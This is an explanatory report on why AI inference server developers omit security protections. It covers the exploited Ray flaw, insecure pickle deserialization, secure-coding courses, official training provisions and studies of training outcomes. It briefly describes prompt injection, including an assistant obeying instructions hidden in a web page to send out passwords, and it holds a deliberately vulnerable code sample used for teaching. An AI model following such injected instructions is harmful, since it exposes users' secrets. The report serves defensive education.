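One team in the contest stored its log with SQLCipher, a database library that encrypts data and automatically checks it for tampering, but turned off the tampering check. The team's description of the change is unusually clear evidence that the reason was performance: "Improve performance by disabling per-page MAC protection" (a MAC is a code that reveals tampering). Votipka and colleagues point out that SQLCipher's documentation was unclear, so the team may have believed that a check of the whole database remained. Developers can therefore take a shortcut deliberately and still misunderstand what protection they are giving up.

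Although the contest rewarded speed, this was the only one of the 182 vulnerabilities in which a team had disabled a library's protection. Speed may have influenced other teams too, but a team that never adds a protection has no reason to record why.

Industrial developers mostly reject trading security for faster delivery. Gasiba and colleagues asked developers to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether it is acceptable to disregard secure coding guidelines to finish work sooner. Every group averaged between 2.1 and 2.7, whether grouped by industry, programming language or experience. Developers were more tolerant of ignoring guidelines they considered unreasonable, with averages of about 3.

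These averages probably understate how often developers cut corners, since few people like to admit it. The question was also about finishing the work faster, not making the program run faster. When the researchers asked why developers didn't use the guidelines, 12 said security wasn't a requirement and nine said they focused on products instead. Only two mentioned real-time constraints, the answer closest to a performance workaround.

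Time pressure is harder to assess. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier pilot in which 57.4% of 59 developers thought they had enough time to write secure code. Those developers were attending a three-day workshop on secure coding, so their employers had already set aside time for security. In the larger survey, developers were less likely to agree that they had enough time than to agree with any other statement about working conditions and skills.

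The best evidence that AI developers knowingly trade security for performance is still their own written explanations. PyTorch's maintainers gave performance as their reason for leaving out authorization and encryption, so ignorance and inattention don't explain the omission. But developers can judge such a trade only if somebody measures it, as one developer did when proposing a safer hash for vLLM's prefix cache.

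### The code was safe until someone moved it

The contest and the password experiments can't test this explanation, because the participants wrote code for one stated purpose and nobody later used it for another. AI software often starts on a researcher's own machines and ends up in a commercial service. The evidence therefore has to come from real cases, of which Ray is the best documented.

Ray is an open-source system for spreading Python programs over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a large model. Users submit code through a web interface, and Ray runs it. Running submitted code is Ray's purpose, so its developers didn't consider this a flaw. They also didn't require a login, because they expected operators to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network.

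In 2023, security researchers reported that anyone who could reach this interface could run commands on the machines behind it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the listing, arguing that it had told operators in its documentation not to expose Ray to untrusted networks. It fixed several other flaws reported at the time but left this behaviour in place.

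In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray installations since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers used the victims' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and the compromised machines also held database passwords and access keys for other services. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked installations to find and infect others. By then, Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray installations reachable from the internet. Ray's developers added a login token around the same time, but operators had to turn it on.

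Speed doesn't seem to have been Anyscale's motive for leaving a login out of Ray, since it defended the choice by pointing to the protected network it expected operators to provide. That expectation was reasonable for a research cluster behind a firewall, but it failed when operators made Ray reachable from the internet, which is easy to do by accident. A rented cloud machine may have a public address, and a setting meant to let a colleague open Ray's dashboard from home may let everyone else open it too.

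A network that is closed to the internet isn't necessarily private either. Employees' laptops, contractors' accounts and unrelated programs may have access to it, and an attacker needs to take over only one. An attacker can also get in through an inference server itself, for example with the malicious picture links described earlier.

vLLM's documented warning to isolate the traffic between machines rests on the same assumption. Isolation keeps strangers out, but the machines inside still trust one another, as they did in the older engine's pickle flaw. The private network therefore protects the installation only until the first break-in.

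The warning also has to reach whoever deploys the software. When developers copy code into another project, as SGLang's developers did with vLLM's, the documentation may not go with it. Two respondents to the survey by Gasiba and colleagues said they didn't use secure coding guidelines because their software ran in a secure environment. That may well have been true at the time, but a customer could later install the software elsewhere.

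When code is moved to a new setting, the operator often doesn't know what assumptions its original developer made, and the developer didn't know where the code would end up. vLLM's sparse tensor flaw arose from a similar gap in knowledge between its developers and PyTorch's.

### Why speed wins

A developer who makes a server faster can measure the gain and publish it the same day. Speed benchmarks don't detect missing protections, so the tests behind LMCache's advertised throughput gains couldn't have revealed its pickle flaw. Such a flaw may go unnoticed for years, and the eventual attack may hit someone else's customers.

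Suppose that dropping a protection saves an amount *g* each year, that the yearly chance of a successful attack because of it is *p*, and that the attack would cause a loss *L*. The protection is worth keeping overall if

*p* × *L* > *g*.

But if the people who decide would bear only a share *s* of the loss, it pays them to drop the protection whenever

*g* > *s* × *p* × *L*.

In an invented example, dropping a protection saves a company €10,000 a year but exposes it and others to a 2% annual chance of an attack that causes a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €40,000 a year, so the protection is well worth keeping. But if the company bears only a tenth of the loss, its own expected loss is €4,000 a year, and it gains €6,000 a year by dropping the protection. For volunteers who maintain free software, the share of the loss they bear, *s*, may be close to zero, because the losses fall on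 the operators and their users.

The contest had a somewhat similar structure. Teams earned points for speed as soon as they submitted their programs, but were penalized for security flaws only later, if a rival found them. In the freelancer experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues offered €100 for the job. When the description didn't mention security, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted, but when it did, only 11 of 31 accepted. One freelancer who had stored passwords in readable form asked for another €20 to protect them. A client who doesn't know to ask for security will tend to choose the cheaper offer, just as an operator comparing inference servers by throughput will tend to choose the faster one.

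These incentives can lead to shortcuts without anyone making a cynical decision. If a manager asks only for lower latency, developers will spend their time and attention on latency. That focus could produce many of the omissions attributed to inattention in the password experiments, and it also favours convenient choices such as pickle.

### Which causes could training change?

Lack of knowledge is the cause that training could most plausibly address. Most of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment didn't find the missing range check even after a warning, so they probably needed to learn what such a flaw looks like. For AI developers, that would mean practising on cases such as a tensor position outside its declared shape. Lectures alone may not be enough, since many of the contest teams left out protections their course had covered.

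Attention is harder to change with a course, because developers have to remember the lesson months later while working on something else. Training could build habits, such as asking who can connect to each new socket. But in the password experiments, adding an instruction to the task improved results. A manager could do the same by adding one sentence, such as "reject positions outside the declared shape", to the task description.

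Training could also help when developers trade security for speed because of a wrong estimate. A developer who learns how little time it takes to authenticate a short message has little reason to skip authentication for speed. But if dropping a protection benefits the employer and harms its customers, teaching developers about the risk does not remove that incentive.

Training is least promising for code that moves to a new setting, because the person who needs it may be an operator at another company who never takes the course. Training could teach developers to write down their assumptions and operators to look for them. But it wouldn't have helped operators who didn't realise that their Ray installation was reachable from the internet, whereas requiring a login by default would have protected many of them.

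## What do secure coding courses for AI developers teach?

Training can correct a developer's ignorance of a flaw only if the course covers it. Courses with both AI and security in their titles cover very different topics, and few address the mistakes that inference server developers have made.

### Three subjects with similar names

Some courses cover the software around a model, meaning the sockets, caches, file loaders and web addresses that carry data to and from it. The flaws in vLLM, SGLang and LMCache are in this kind of software, and many of them could also occur in programs unrelated to AI.

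Others are about the model itself. An attacker may alter a picture so that the model misclassifies it (evasion), plant bad examples in the training data (poisoning), or query the model to find out whether a particular record was in that data (membership inference). With language models, the best-known danger is prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. These attacks can work even if the server has no programming errors.

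A third group of courses teaches developers to use AI coding tools safely, even when the software they are building, such as a payroll system, doesn't involve AI. These tools may write vulnerable code, or an attacker may use hostile text to take control of them.

The title "secure AI development" could describe any of these. A developer who writes messaging code for an inference server might sign up for such a course and spend two days on altered images, or an hour on coding assistants.

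### How the courses compare

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group at the Linux Foundation, offers two free courses, a general one and one on AI coding tools. The general course's outline doesn't mention AI. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developing Secure Software (LFD121)*, it begins with requirements, design and the reuse of other people's software. It then covers implementation, including input validation and calls to other programs, and ends with testing, threat modelling and cryptography. The course takes 14 to 18 hours, according to OpenSSF's *Free Course*. Students who pass the final exam get a certificate valid for two years.

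*A Brief Introduction to Developing Secure Software* (Wheeler, 2024) summarises the advice in slides. Developers should describe exactly which inputs they accept and reject everything else, put their checks where an attacker can't bypass them, and release software that is secure by default. The practical exercises are optional, and OpenSSF's *Labs* lists 15 as finished and 25 as planned.

The course on AI coding tools is much shorter and should take about an hour, according to *A New Course on Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* (Wheeler, 2025). It covers attacks on the developer's own machine as well as flaws in the code that an assistant produces. One lesson is about what Wheeler calls the "lethal trifecta", which is when an assistant reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Such an assistant could follow instructions hidden in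 a web page and send a company's passwords to an attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack, so the course teaches developers to restrict what an assistant can read, reach and send. The Linux Foundation's outline for *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development (LFEL1012)* ends with a chapter on reviewing changes, whether a person or an assistant wrote them.

*SEC545* is a five-day course from SANS, a company that trains security professionals. Students attack and defend a complete AI application, including its document database, its agents (models that can use other software) and the pipeline that trains and deploys its models. They do 20 practical exercises and finish with a contest in which they find and repair flaws in the application's infrastructure. The course prepares them for a separate certification exam.

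University courses mostly focus on the model. *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024), taught at the University of Idaho, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, with defences against each. Its objectives require students to program both attacks and defences. *IST 597*, a 2022 course on the same subject, had students present research papers and complete a project.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, has taught a two-day course with modules on evasion, poisoning, membership inference and two ways of extracting information from a model. Students worked through more than 20 notebooks (documents that mix explanation with runnable code) and took them home.

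| Course | Main subject | Length | Practice and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF, general | Software of any kind | 14–18 hours | Optional exercises, final exam |
| Wheeler, AI coding tools | Using AI coding tools | About 1 hour | No exam in the outline |
| SANS | AI applications and their infrastructure | 5 days, or 30 hours of self-study | 20 exercises, a contest, preparation for a separate exam |
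| Vakanski | Attacks on models | One semester | Programming attacks and defences |
| NVIDIA | Attacks on models | 2 days | More than 20 notebooks |

Some courses combine general software security with machine learning security. Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* describes a twelve-hour course that covers trust boundaries and prompt injection and ends with a workshop on threat modelling, working out systematically who might attack a system and how. Fast Lane's *Machine Learning Security (MLSEC)* starts with common software errors before turning to machine learning. Developers of inference servers probably need both subjects, because these servers have ordinary programming flaws in unusual places.

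Who a course is meant for matters as much as what it teaches. SANS lists AI security specialists, cloud security engineers and leaders of defensive teams among the people who should take its course. They may find an open socket during an audit, but the programmer who opened it was probably trying to improve throughput, and nothing in that list would lead them to enrol.

### Which flaws do the courses cover?

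The table shows whether each syllabus covers four of the flaws described earlier: unpickling messages from a socket, sharing a cache between customers, dropping a validation check, and leaving data in GPU memory. "Taught" means a listed topic covers the mistake, "implied" means a student could work it out from a related topic, and "absent" means no listed topic is closely related to it.

| Course | Pickle on a socket | Shared cache | Disabled validation | Uncleared memory |
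|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF, general | Taught | Implied | Taught | Implied |
| Wheeler, AI coding tools | Implied | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| SANS | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Vakanski | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NVIDIA | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The general course does best, although it has the least to do with AI. It has a lesson on insecure deserialization, several on validating input and one on reading or writing outside a region of memory. It also has a lesson and a finished exercise on debugging and assertion code, which was involved in the TensorFlow Lite flaws. But the exercise on deserialization is still only planned, so students read about the mistake behind ShadowMQ without practising how to fix it.

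Its coverage of caches is weaker. One lesson tells developers to avoid caching sensitive information, but it comes among lessons on web pages and cookies, so it is probably about browser caches. Another introduces side channels. To apply these lessons to a language model, a student would have to combine them and realise that the model's stored keys and values are also a cache. The closest lessons to uncleared memory cover releasing memory, which doesn't clear it, and limiting what a program reveals.

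SANS's course partly covers the risks of pickle. Students learn that the format is dangerous and practise attacks that use it, but only in model files, where the remedies include scanning the file and checking its digital signature before loading. Neither remedy helps with a socket that receives thousands of short messages a second from other processes. Students might well apply the lesson to sockets, but they might equally conclude that pickle is only a problem with downloaded models.

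The course on coding tools is marked "implied" for deserialization and missing checks because it teaches developers to review generated code for vulnerabilities, and a competent reviewer should know about both. The course lasts an hour, which isn't long enough to teach all of those vulnerabilities.

Vakanski's and NVIDIA's courses are both about attacks on models, so their "absent" entries aren't a criticism, but neither course replaces learning to secure the server. NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM had pickle flaws, yet none of the modules in NVIDIA's course is about flaws of that kind.

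A list of topics is limited evidence of what a course teaches, because instructors can cover more than they list and a general method can uncover a flaw that nobody has named. In SANS's threat modelling exercise, for example, a student who drew every connection in an inference server would probably notice the socket between its processes. They would be less likely to notice a bounds check that runs only in the debug build, because the diagram shows connections, not individual lines of code.

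Teaching material on pickle is easy to find. CMD+CTRL Security's *LAB 268* is a ten-minute exercise in repairing Python code that deserializes untrusted data, and NICCS, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity training, lists an exercise with the same aim. An employer could add either to an AI course at almost no expense. None of the five syllabuses includes a comparable exercise on prefix caching or GPU memory, so an employer would probably have to write one.

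### A sample exercise: the pickle inside a safe format

An exercise on pickle should cover more than the obvious call to `recv_pyobj()`. LMCache's developers used msgpack, a safe format, but their code still unpickled data from the network. The exercise below is a simplified, invented version of that mistake.

The instructor hands out a proposed change with this description: "Use msgpack for messages between machines. Extension type 7 carries a tensor's shape and number format." The server listens on an address that other machines can reach, and senders don't need a key. The instructor asks for an ordinary code review without naming the flaw, because nobody will name it for the developers at work.

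```python
def decode_extra(code, data):
    if code == 7:
        return pickle.loads(data)
    return msgpack.ExtType(code, data)

def on_message(raw):
    msg = msgpack.unpackb(raw, ext_hook=decode_extra)
    if msg["type"] != "cache_ready":
        return
    mark_ready(msg["request_id"], msg["tensor"])
```

The question a reviewer should ask is: "Who can send these bytes, and what code runs on them before the first check?"

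To answer it, the student follows a message through the program. Anyone on the network can send one. The server passes it to `unpackb()`, which reads the values one by one. When `unpackb()` reaches an extension block, it calls `decode_extra()`, which unpickles the data if the block is type 7. The server checks the message's type only after `unpackb()` has finished, and by then any malicious code in the pickled data would already have run.

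Next, the student writes a repair. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0023*, a guide to safe deserialization in Python, advises using pickle only if the design allows no text-based alternative. A shape is a short list of whole numbers and a number format is a word, so plain values are enough here:

```python
def decode_extra(code, data):
    if code != 7:
        raise ValueError("unknown extension type")
    shape, number_format = msgpack.unpackb(data)   # plain values only
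    if number_format not in ("float16", "bfloat16", "float32"):
        raise ValueError("unknown number format")
    if not all(type(n) is int and n > 0 for n in shape):
        raise ValueError("bad shape")
    if math.prod(shape) > MAX_ELEMENTS:
        raise ValueError("tensor too large")
    return shape, number_format
```

Many students will probably leave out the last check and limit only the individual dimensions, for example to 65,536 each. A shape of 30,000 by 30,000, the example that vLLM's developers gave for sparse tensors, would still pass, so students also have to check the product of the dimensions.

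The repair still lets strangers announce that a tensor is ready when it isn't, so a careful student will ask for authentication too.

The instructor can also use the exercise to show where general advice needs adapting. The OpenSSF guide recommends JSON or YAML, with Base64 for binary data. Base64 makes data a third larger. That doesn't matter for a tensor's description, but it would turn the 5.2 GB of cached instructions from the earlier example into 6.9 GB, so a developer moving whole caches has a good reason to prefer a binary format. YAML also needs care because some loading functions in the usual Python library can build arbitrary objects.

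Reviewers can ask different questions about the other flaws. For a shared cache, they can ask whose earlier work a request might reuse and whether either customer could notice. For validation, they can ask which line rejects a position outside the declared shape and whether that line runs in the released program. For GPU memory, they can ask who used the memory last and who gets it next. These questions are more specific than "is this secure?", and reviewers can answer them by reading the code or its documentation.

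### What official documents say about training

Official guidance on training is brief. Under provision 1.2.2 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), organisations "shall" give developers "training in secure coding and system design techniques specific to AI development". The training should focus on vulnerabilities in algorithms, models and "associated software". Another provision requires them to adapt AI security training to each person's role.

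The code is voluntary. The government defines "shall" as marking a requirement of the code, so a company must provide the training if it wants to say that it follows the code.

The European standards body ETSI repeated the training provision word for word in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. It adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Those deadlines don't apply to companies that build AI. In Estonia's catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations, so the catalogue doesn't connect the standard to any EU law. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

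The words "associated software" are broad enough to include an inference server, but ETSI's May 2025 implementation guide includes little about servers in its examples for this provision. For a chatbot, it suggests teaching engineers to validate input against prompt injection. For a fraud detection model, it suggests training on adversarial attacks, and for a company that provides a language model, it adds design techniques against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The guide also refers readers to general secure coding advice and presents its examples as illustrations, not a complete list.

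Input validation is an odd choice as ETSI's main example of a defense against prompt injection, because a program can't reliably reject a malicious instruction written in ordinary English. Input validation would have worked better against vLLM's sparse tensor flaw, because an exact rule lets a program reliably reject a tensor position outside the declared shape.

Under the guide, small organisations can meet the provision with written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring instead of a formal course. A small team could therefore use a review exercise like the one above as part of its training.

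Both the UK code and the European standard exclude academics who build AI systems only for research and won't deploy them. The exclusion is reasonable for a laboratory experiment. But if the software later becomes a commercial service, the provision would apply only once someone planned to deploy it, and much of the code might already be written by then. Volunteers on an open-source project may also have no organisation to train them.

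The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for secure software development and an AI supplement to it, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024). The website of P-SSCRM, another security framework, matches the supplement's tasks to P-SSCRM's own and pairs one of the supplement's tasks, PO.2.2, with role-specific training.

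*NIST SP 800-218A*, an online summary, explains that NIST wrote the supplement to carry out an executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the supplement's recommendations don't depend on it, and NIST lists the supplement as final. A developer has to read it together with version 1.1 of the general framework, from February 2022. NIST's draft *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) would replace the general framework but not the AI supplement. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

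None of these training provisions binds a company by itself. A company could also follow the European wording loosely by teaching its developers only about prompt injection, which covers none of the four flaws in the table. A buyer who wants developers trained on those flaws could name them in the contract.

### How many developers get any training?

Many developers have never been offered security training. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) surveyed 962 people who code frequently, at work or on open-source projects, and asked whether anyone had ever offered them training relevant to software security or privacy. Of these, 495 (51.5%) said no, 381 (39.6%) said yes, and the rest answered "not applicable".

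The share who had been offered secure coding training is lower still. When the researchers asked those 381 people to describe the training, 40 described general computer security, such as how to spot a fraudulent email, and 27 described privacy training. Another 75 left the answer blank and 19 gave irrelevant answers. The remaining 220 people, or 22.9% of the whole sample, described training in secure coding. Even if everyone who gave a blank or irrelevant answer had been offered it too, the share would be only about 33%.

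Not everyone who was offered training attended it. At least five people said they hadn't or couldn't, one of them because of "project pressures". The sample may also differ from developers in general, because Ryan and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and a conference talk. People who volunteer for a survey on secure coding are probably more interested in security than most developers, in which case the true share would be lower. The survey wasn't specifically about AI developers.

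Ryan and colleagues also looked for the features of good training in seven earlier studies. All seven discussed making the training relevant to developers' own work and giving them something they could use. Several also recommended continuous training, time set aside for it, interactive exercises, and an expert whom developers can consult. Developers and their organisations value these features, but the researchers found no data on which of them lead to safer code.

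In the survey, 160 of the 220 descriptions suggested that the training was at least slightly relevant. Thirty-five people seemed to receive continuous training, while 31 had it once a year or only once. Eleven mentioned mentoring, and 39 clearly had none. The descriptions averaged only 78 characters, so many people may have left details out. For example, the researchers couldn't tell whether the training was interactive in 149 cases.

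People wrote more favourably about training that was relevant to them. The correlation was 0.497, so relevance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in tone. The correlation may be too high, because one researcher judged both relevance and tone from the same short answers, and someone who disliked a course is likely to call it irrelevant. One respondent dismissed Secure Code Warrior, a commercial training platform, as "mostly a waste of time" because it covered problems the team didn't have. Six others mentioned the platform favourably, so the same material can suit one team and not another.

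Each of the five courses in the comparison falls short of at least one of these standards. The SANS course is highly interactive but lasts only a week. OpenSSF's general course covers more of the relevant flaws, but its examples don't come from inference servers and its exercises are optional. Neither course can provide a colleague to answer questions months later, so an employer would have to arrange that separately.

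Ryan and colleagues describe one of the earlier studies, in which a security auditor periodically checked which mistakes developers were making and gave them a small amount of training on just those. This practice would suit AI projects particularly well. SGLang's maintainers could start with the more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` and similar functions that Orca counted in their code. vLLM's maintainers could use their own advisories, starting with the sparse tensor flaw that took them three attempts to fix.

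## Does secure coding training reduce vulnerabilities?

Secure coding training probably helps developers avoid some flaws soon afterwards, on tasks like those it covers. Nobody has shown that the benefit lasts, or that it extends to the kinds of flaws found in inference servers. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues reported finding no earlier work that focused mainly on whether such training leads to safer code, though a small experiment has since tested this directly. Most of the other evidence comes from quizzes, contests and companies' own figures.

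These sources measure different things. Quizzes test what developers can recall, while set tasks test whether they apply it when programming, though usually in a small program. Customers care about flaws in shipped products, but the number found also depends on reviewers, tools, deadlines and how hard outsiders look. A good quiz score is the weakest evidence that training reduces vulnerabilities, because a developer can know the right answer and still write unsafe code, as some students in the password experiments described earlier said they had.

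### Quizzes and opinions

The best-known quiz result comes from Denim Group, a professional services firm. According to Dark Reading's *Study* (2013), the firm asked about 600 application developers 15 questions about secure coding, gave them a course and tested them again. The average score rose from 59% to 74%, or a little over two more correct answers out of 15. The share scoring about 70% or more rose from 27% to roughly two thirds, a larger increase mainly because the average crossed the 70% mark.

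Denim Group did not have an untrained group retake the quiz, and Dark Reading doesn't report whether the questions were the same or how soon the second test followed. The firm also gave the course, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The first round of answers is more informative, because most developers could recognise cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in someone else's browser, but most couldn't say how to fix it.

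Siemens, the German industrial company, has trained its developers with games. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (Gasiba, Lechner and Pinto-Albuquerque, 2021) describes 13 one-day events between 2017 and 2020 with more than 200 players. Teams earned points by solving problems in C, C++, Java and web programming. In a later version, players repaired vulnerable code while an automatic coach gave hints.

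The players liked the games. In surveys after four of the events, 76% of the answers to statements about security awareness were positive, but "I feel that I am prepared to handle secure coding related issues at work" was one of the two lowest-rated of these statements. Positive answers about behaviour rose from 71% to 92% with the later version, but the players were judging themselves, and the game's designers collected the answers. Gasiba and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

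The later version could have provided better evidence because it automatically checks whether each repair is acceptable. Siemens could have asked trained and untrained developers to make the same repairs a month after an event and compared the results. In *Raising Security Awareness using Cybersecurity Challenges in Embedded Programming Courses* (2021), students who used the platform at university agreed that the challenges improved their secure coding skills but weren't entirely sure that paying attention to secure coding improved the quality of their code.

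In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to see security flaws either in textbook examples or in altered copies of their own projects, then compared survey answers from 71 students. Random assignment makes this a fair way to compare how well students think they understand each lesson, but their opinions can't show which group would later write safer code.

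### Twelve developers, before and after

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers build part of a web application twice, before and after training, and counted the flaws in their code. Half the developers had more than five years of professional experience.

Both times, the developers started from the same empty Java project and used the same AI model, GPT-5.2, through the same web page. They added features such as login, password reset, administrator roles and document handling. The requirements described what the system should do but not how to secure it.

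The researchers wrote two sets of tasks and adjusted them in pilot runs until both took similar effort. Half the developers did set A before training and set B after it, while the other half did the reverse. If one set were easier, it would help half the group before training and the other half afterwards, so the effect would roughly cancel out.

The training combined security lessons, a method for deciding which layer of the software should contain each protection, and a structure for writing prompts. With this structure, developers told the model what to build, who could access what, which inputs to accept, how to handle errors and which security assumptions to follow. Two of the authors then independently reviewed all 24 programs using a written guide and discussed any disagreements.

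| Severity | Before training | After training | Left per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 | 5 | 0.4 |
| High | 80 | 54 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | 2.8 |
| Low | 20 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Total | 162 | 111 | 9.3 |

The total fell by 31.5%. The main measure was a severity-weighted score, in which a critical weakness counts 4, a high one 3, a medium one 2 and a low one 1. It fell by 38.2%:

before: 4 × 24 + 3 × 80 + 2 × 38 + 20 = 432
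after: 4 × 5 + 3 × 54 + 2 × 33 + 19 = 267.

The most encouraging result was a 79% drop in critical findings. But the developers still left about nine weaknesses each, down from 13.5, and nearly five of those were critical or high severity, so the average program was not fit to release.

Nine developers' weighted scores fell, two stayed the same and one rose, from 36 to 45. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. If nothing had really changed between the two programs, each of the ten scores that moved would have been as likely to rise as to fall, giving 1,024 (2¹⁰) equally likely combinations of rises and falls. The researchers' test ranks the changes by size and counts the combinations at least as lopsided as the observed one. Six are, which gives the reported p-value of 0.0059 (6 ÷ 1,024). The unweighted totals also fell significantly (p = 0.037), so the result doesn't depend on the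 weights.

The improvement varied by type of weakness. Weaknesses in authorization (who may see or change what) fell from 30 to 14, and those in login, password rules and account recovery fell from 47 to 26. Session and browser weaknesses stayed at 8. Weaknesses in cryptography and the handling of secrets and sensitive data fell from 16 to 15, while those that let someone overload or abuse the service rose from 13 to 15.

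Kharma and colleagues suggest that developers can easily state access rules in a prompt, whereas the flaws that persisted depend more on framework defaults, configuration and deeper expertise. The training had also emphasised access and passwords, so developers may have improved most in these areas partly because they had just practised them.

### Was it the training?

Something probably changed between the first program and the second (p = 0.0059), but this does not show that the training was responsible. Every developer wrote the first program before the training, so by the second they had already built a similar application with the same starting project and model. Swapping the task sets controls for differences in difficulty but not for practice, which helps on the second attempt whichever set comes second.

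Kharma and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain everything, partly because the improvement was large and each run began from a clean project. That is plausible, but developers would still remember the earlier run. The study needed a comparison group that wrote both programs without training in between, to show how much practice alone helped. If such a group had gone from 13.5 weaknesses per developer to 12, training would account for 2.75 of the 4.25 weaknesses that disappeared, or about two thirds.

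Developers could also infer from the training that the researchers cared about security. In the password experiments, a single instruction made a large difference without any lessons. Some of the improvement here may likewise have come from attention to security rather than learning. A group told only to "write secure code" before the second program would have helped separate the two effects.

It's also unclear which part of the training worked, because the researchers tested the package as a whole and say they can't separate the effects of its parts. If the benefit came mainly from the lessons, developers might keep it when they move to another tool. But if the prompt structure was the main cause, a company could build that structure into its coding assistant and skip the lessons.

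Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and Kharma and colleagues don't report hiding from them which programs were written after training. A reviewer who expects improvement may search the later programs less thoroughly or rate their flaws less severely. When the two reviewers couldn't agree on a severity, they used the higher rating, but this wouldn't correct a bias they shared. The researchers could easily have reduced this risk by removing the labels, shuffling the 24 programs and having outsiders review them. Even then, a reviewer might have recognised some of the trained developers' code from its comments or structure.

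With only 12 developers, the study can't show who benefits most. The median improvement was 20 points for the less experienced group and 5 for the more experienced one, but that difference could easily arise by chance in groups of six.

The experiment's biggest limitation for AI developers is the kind of code it tested. Kharma and colleagues sorted all 273 findings by the layer where a developer would fix them, and 267 were in the application's logic or its web framework. Only three involved Java's standard library, the layer closest to Python's pickle. None involved the language itself or the tools that build the program. The training mentioned assertions that don't run in production, which is close to the mistake in TensorFlow Lite, but no such flaw appeared in any of the 24 programs. The experiment therefore offers almost no evidence about whether training would have prevented the flaws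 in vLLM, SGLang or LMCache.

### Learning from a tool

A developer can also learn by repairing code with a tool that explains what is wrong. Islam, Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code*, built a tool that highlights the code responsible for a vulnerability, which may be well before the line where the program fails. In their studies with 56 junior developers, participants using existing tools secured only 36.2% of the vulnerable code and often said they didn't know which code had caused the problem.

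Islam and colleagues later tested developers without any tool. Those who had used the new tool had improved more than those who had used others, which suggests that they had learned something and weren't just following the highlights. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 17.0% and its introduction gives 9%. The study compared the tool with other tools, not with a course or with no help. The researchers were also evaluating their own invention, so an independent replication would be useful.

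### What the contests show

The secure-programming contests described earlier provide larger samples and tougher testing. *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) reports that many competitors had just finished a 24-week series of security courses, so the training didn't make flaws rare. Determining whether it reduced them requires comparing teams that took the courses with teams that didn't.

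*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) compared teams that had taken the training courses with teams that had not, but only six of its 101 teams were untrained. The trained teams did worse. After allowing for the task, the programming language and other differences, the paper's statistical model estimated that the odds of rivals finding at least one security bug were 17.7 times as high for trained teams as for untrained ones.

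The uncertainty is enormous. From the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval is

e^(2.872 ± 1.96 × 1.672), or about 0.67 to 468.

The data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to a 468-fold increase. The other six teams all competed in a contest where rivals broke almost every program, so one or two teams with unbroken code could have produced the whole difference. The members of those six teams were also students at US universities, and some may have taken security classes elsewhere.

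Researchers have drawn both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about training from these data, which are too uncertain to support either. The 2016 paper calls the effect "quite large" and suggests that the training may have played a role, without mentioning that the estimate points towards more bugs. Ryan and colleagues note that the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086) and correctly argue that it therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but they also overlook the estimate's direction. They describe a later analysis of the contests, which concluded that experience and training have "at most, a small impact", and a literature review that cited this analysis and asked why education "is not working".

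Parker et al. (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, added a third contest, which brought the total to 130 teams and included more people who hadn't taken the courses. They considered course attendance as a possible predictor of security bugs, but their selection procedure kept programming language and dropped attendance, which didn't improve the model enough. This is a weak null result for the courses because teams chose whether to take them.

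A small hint about whether the training transfers to other tasks comes from the points that teams earned for correct and fast code, before anyone attacked their programs. In the first two contests, teams from the courses scored 119 points higher, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers included the third contest. Parker et al. suggest that the courses taught cryptography, which helped with the first two tasks but not with the third, a database with complicated access rules. If that is right, the benefit was limited to tasks that resembled the course material. Another explanation, from the 2016 paper, is that people from the courses typically had more programming experience and computer science training.

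Ryan and colleagues point out an inconsistency in a laboratory study by Oliveira and others. The text describes security classes and test scores as "highly correlated", but the table gives a correlation of −0.313. If the table is right, developers who had taken classes scored slightly worse. Ryan and colleagues reasonably treat the study as inconclusive.

### Do the skills last, and do they transfer?

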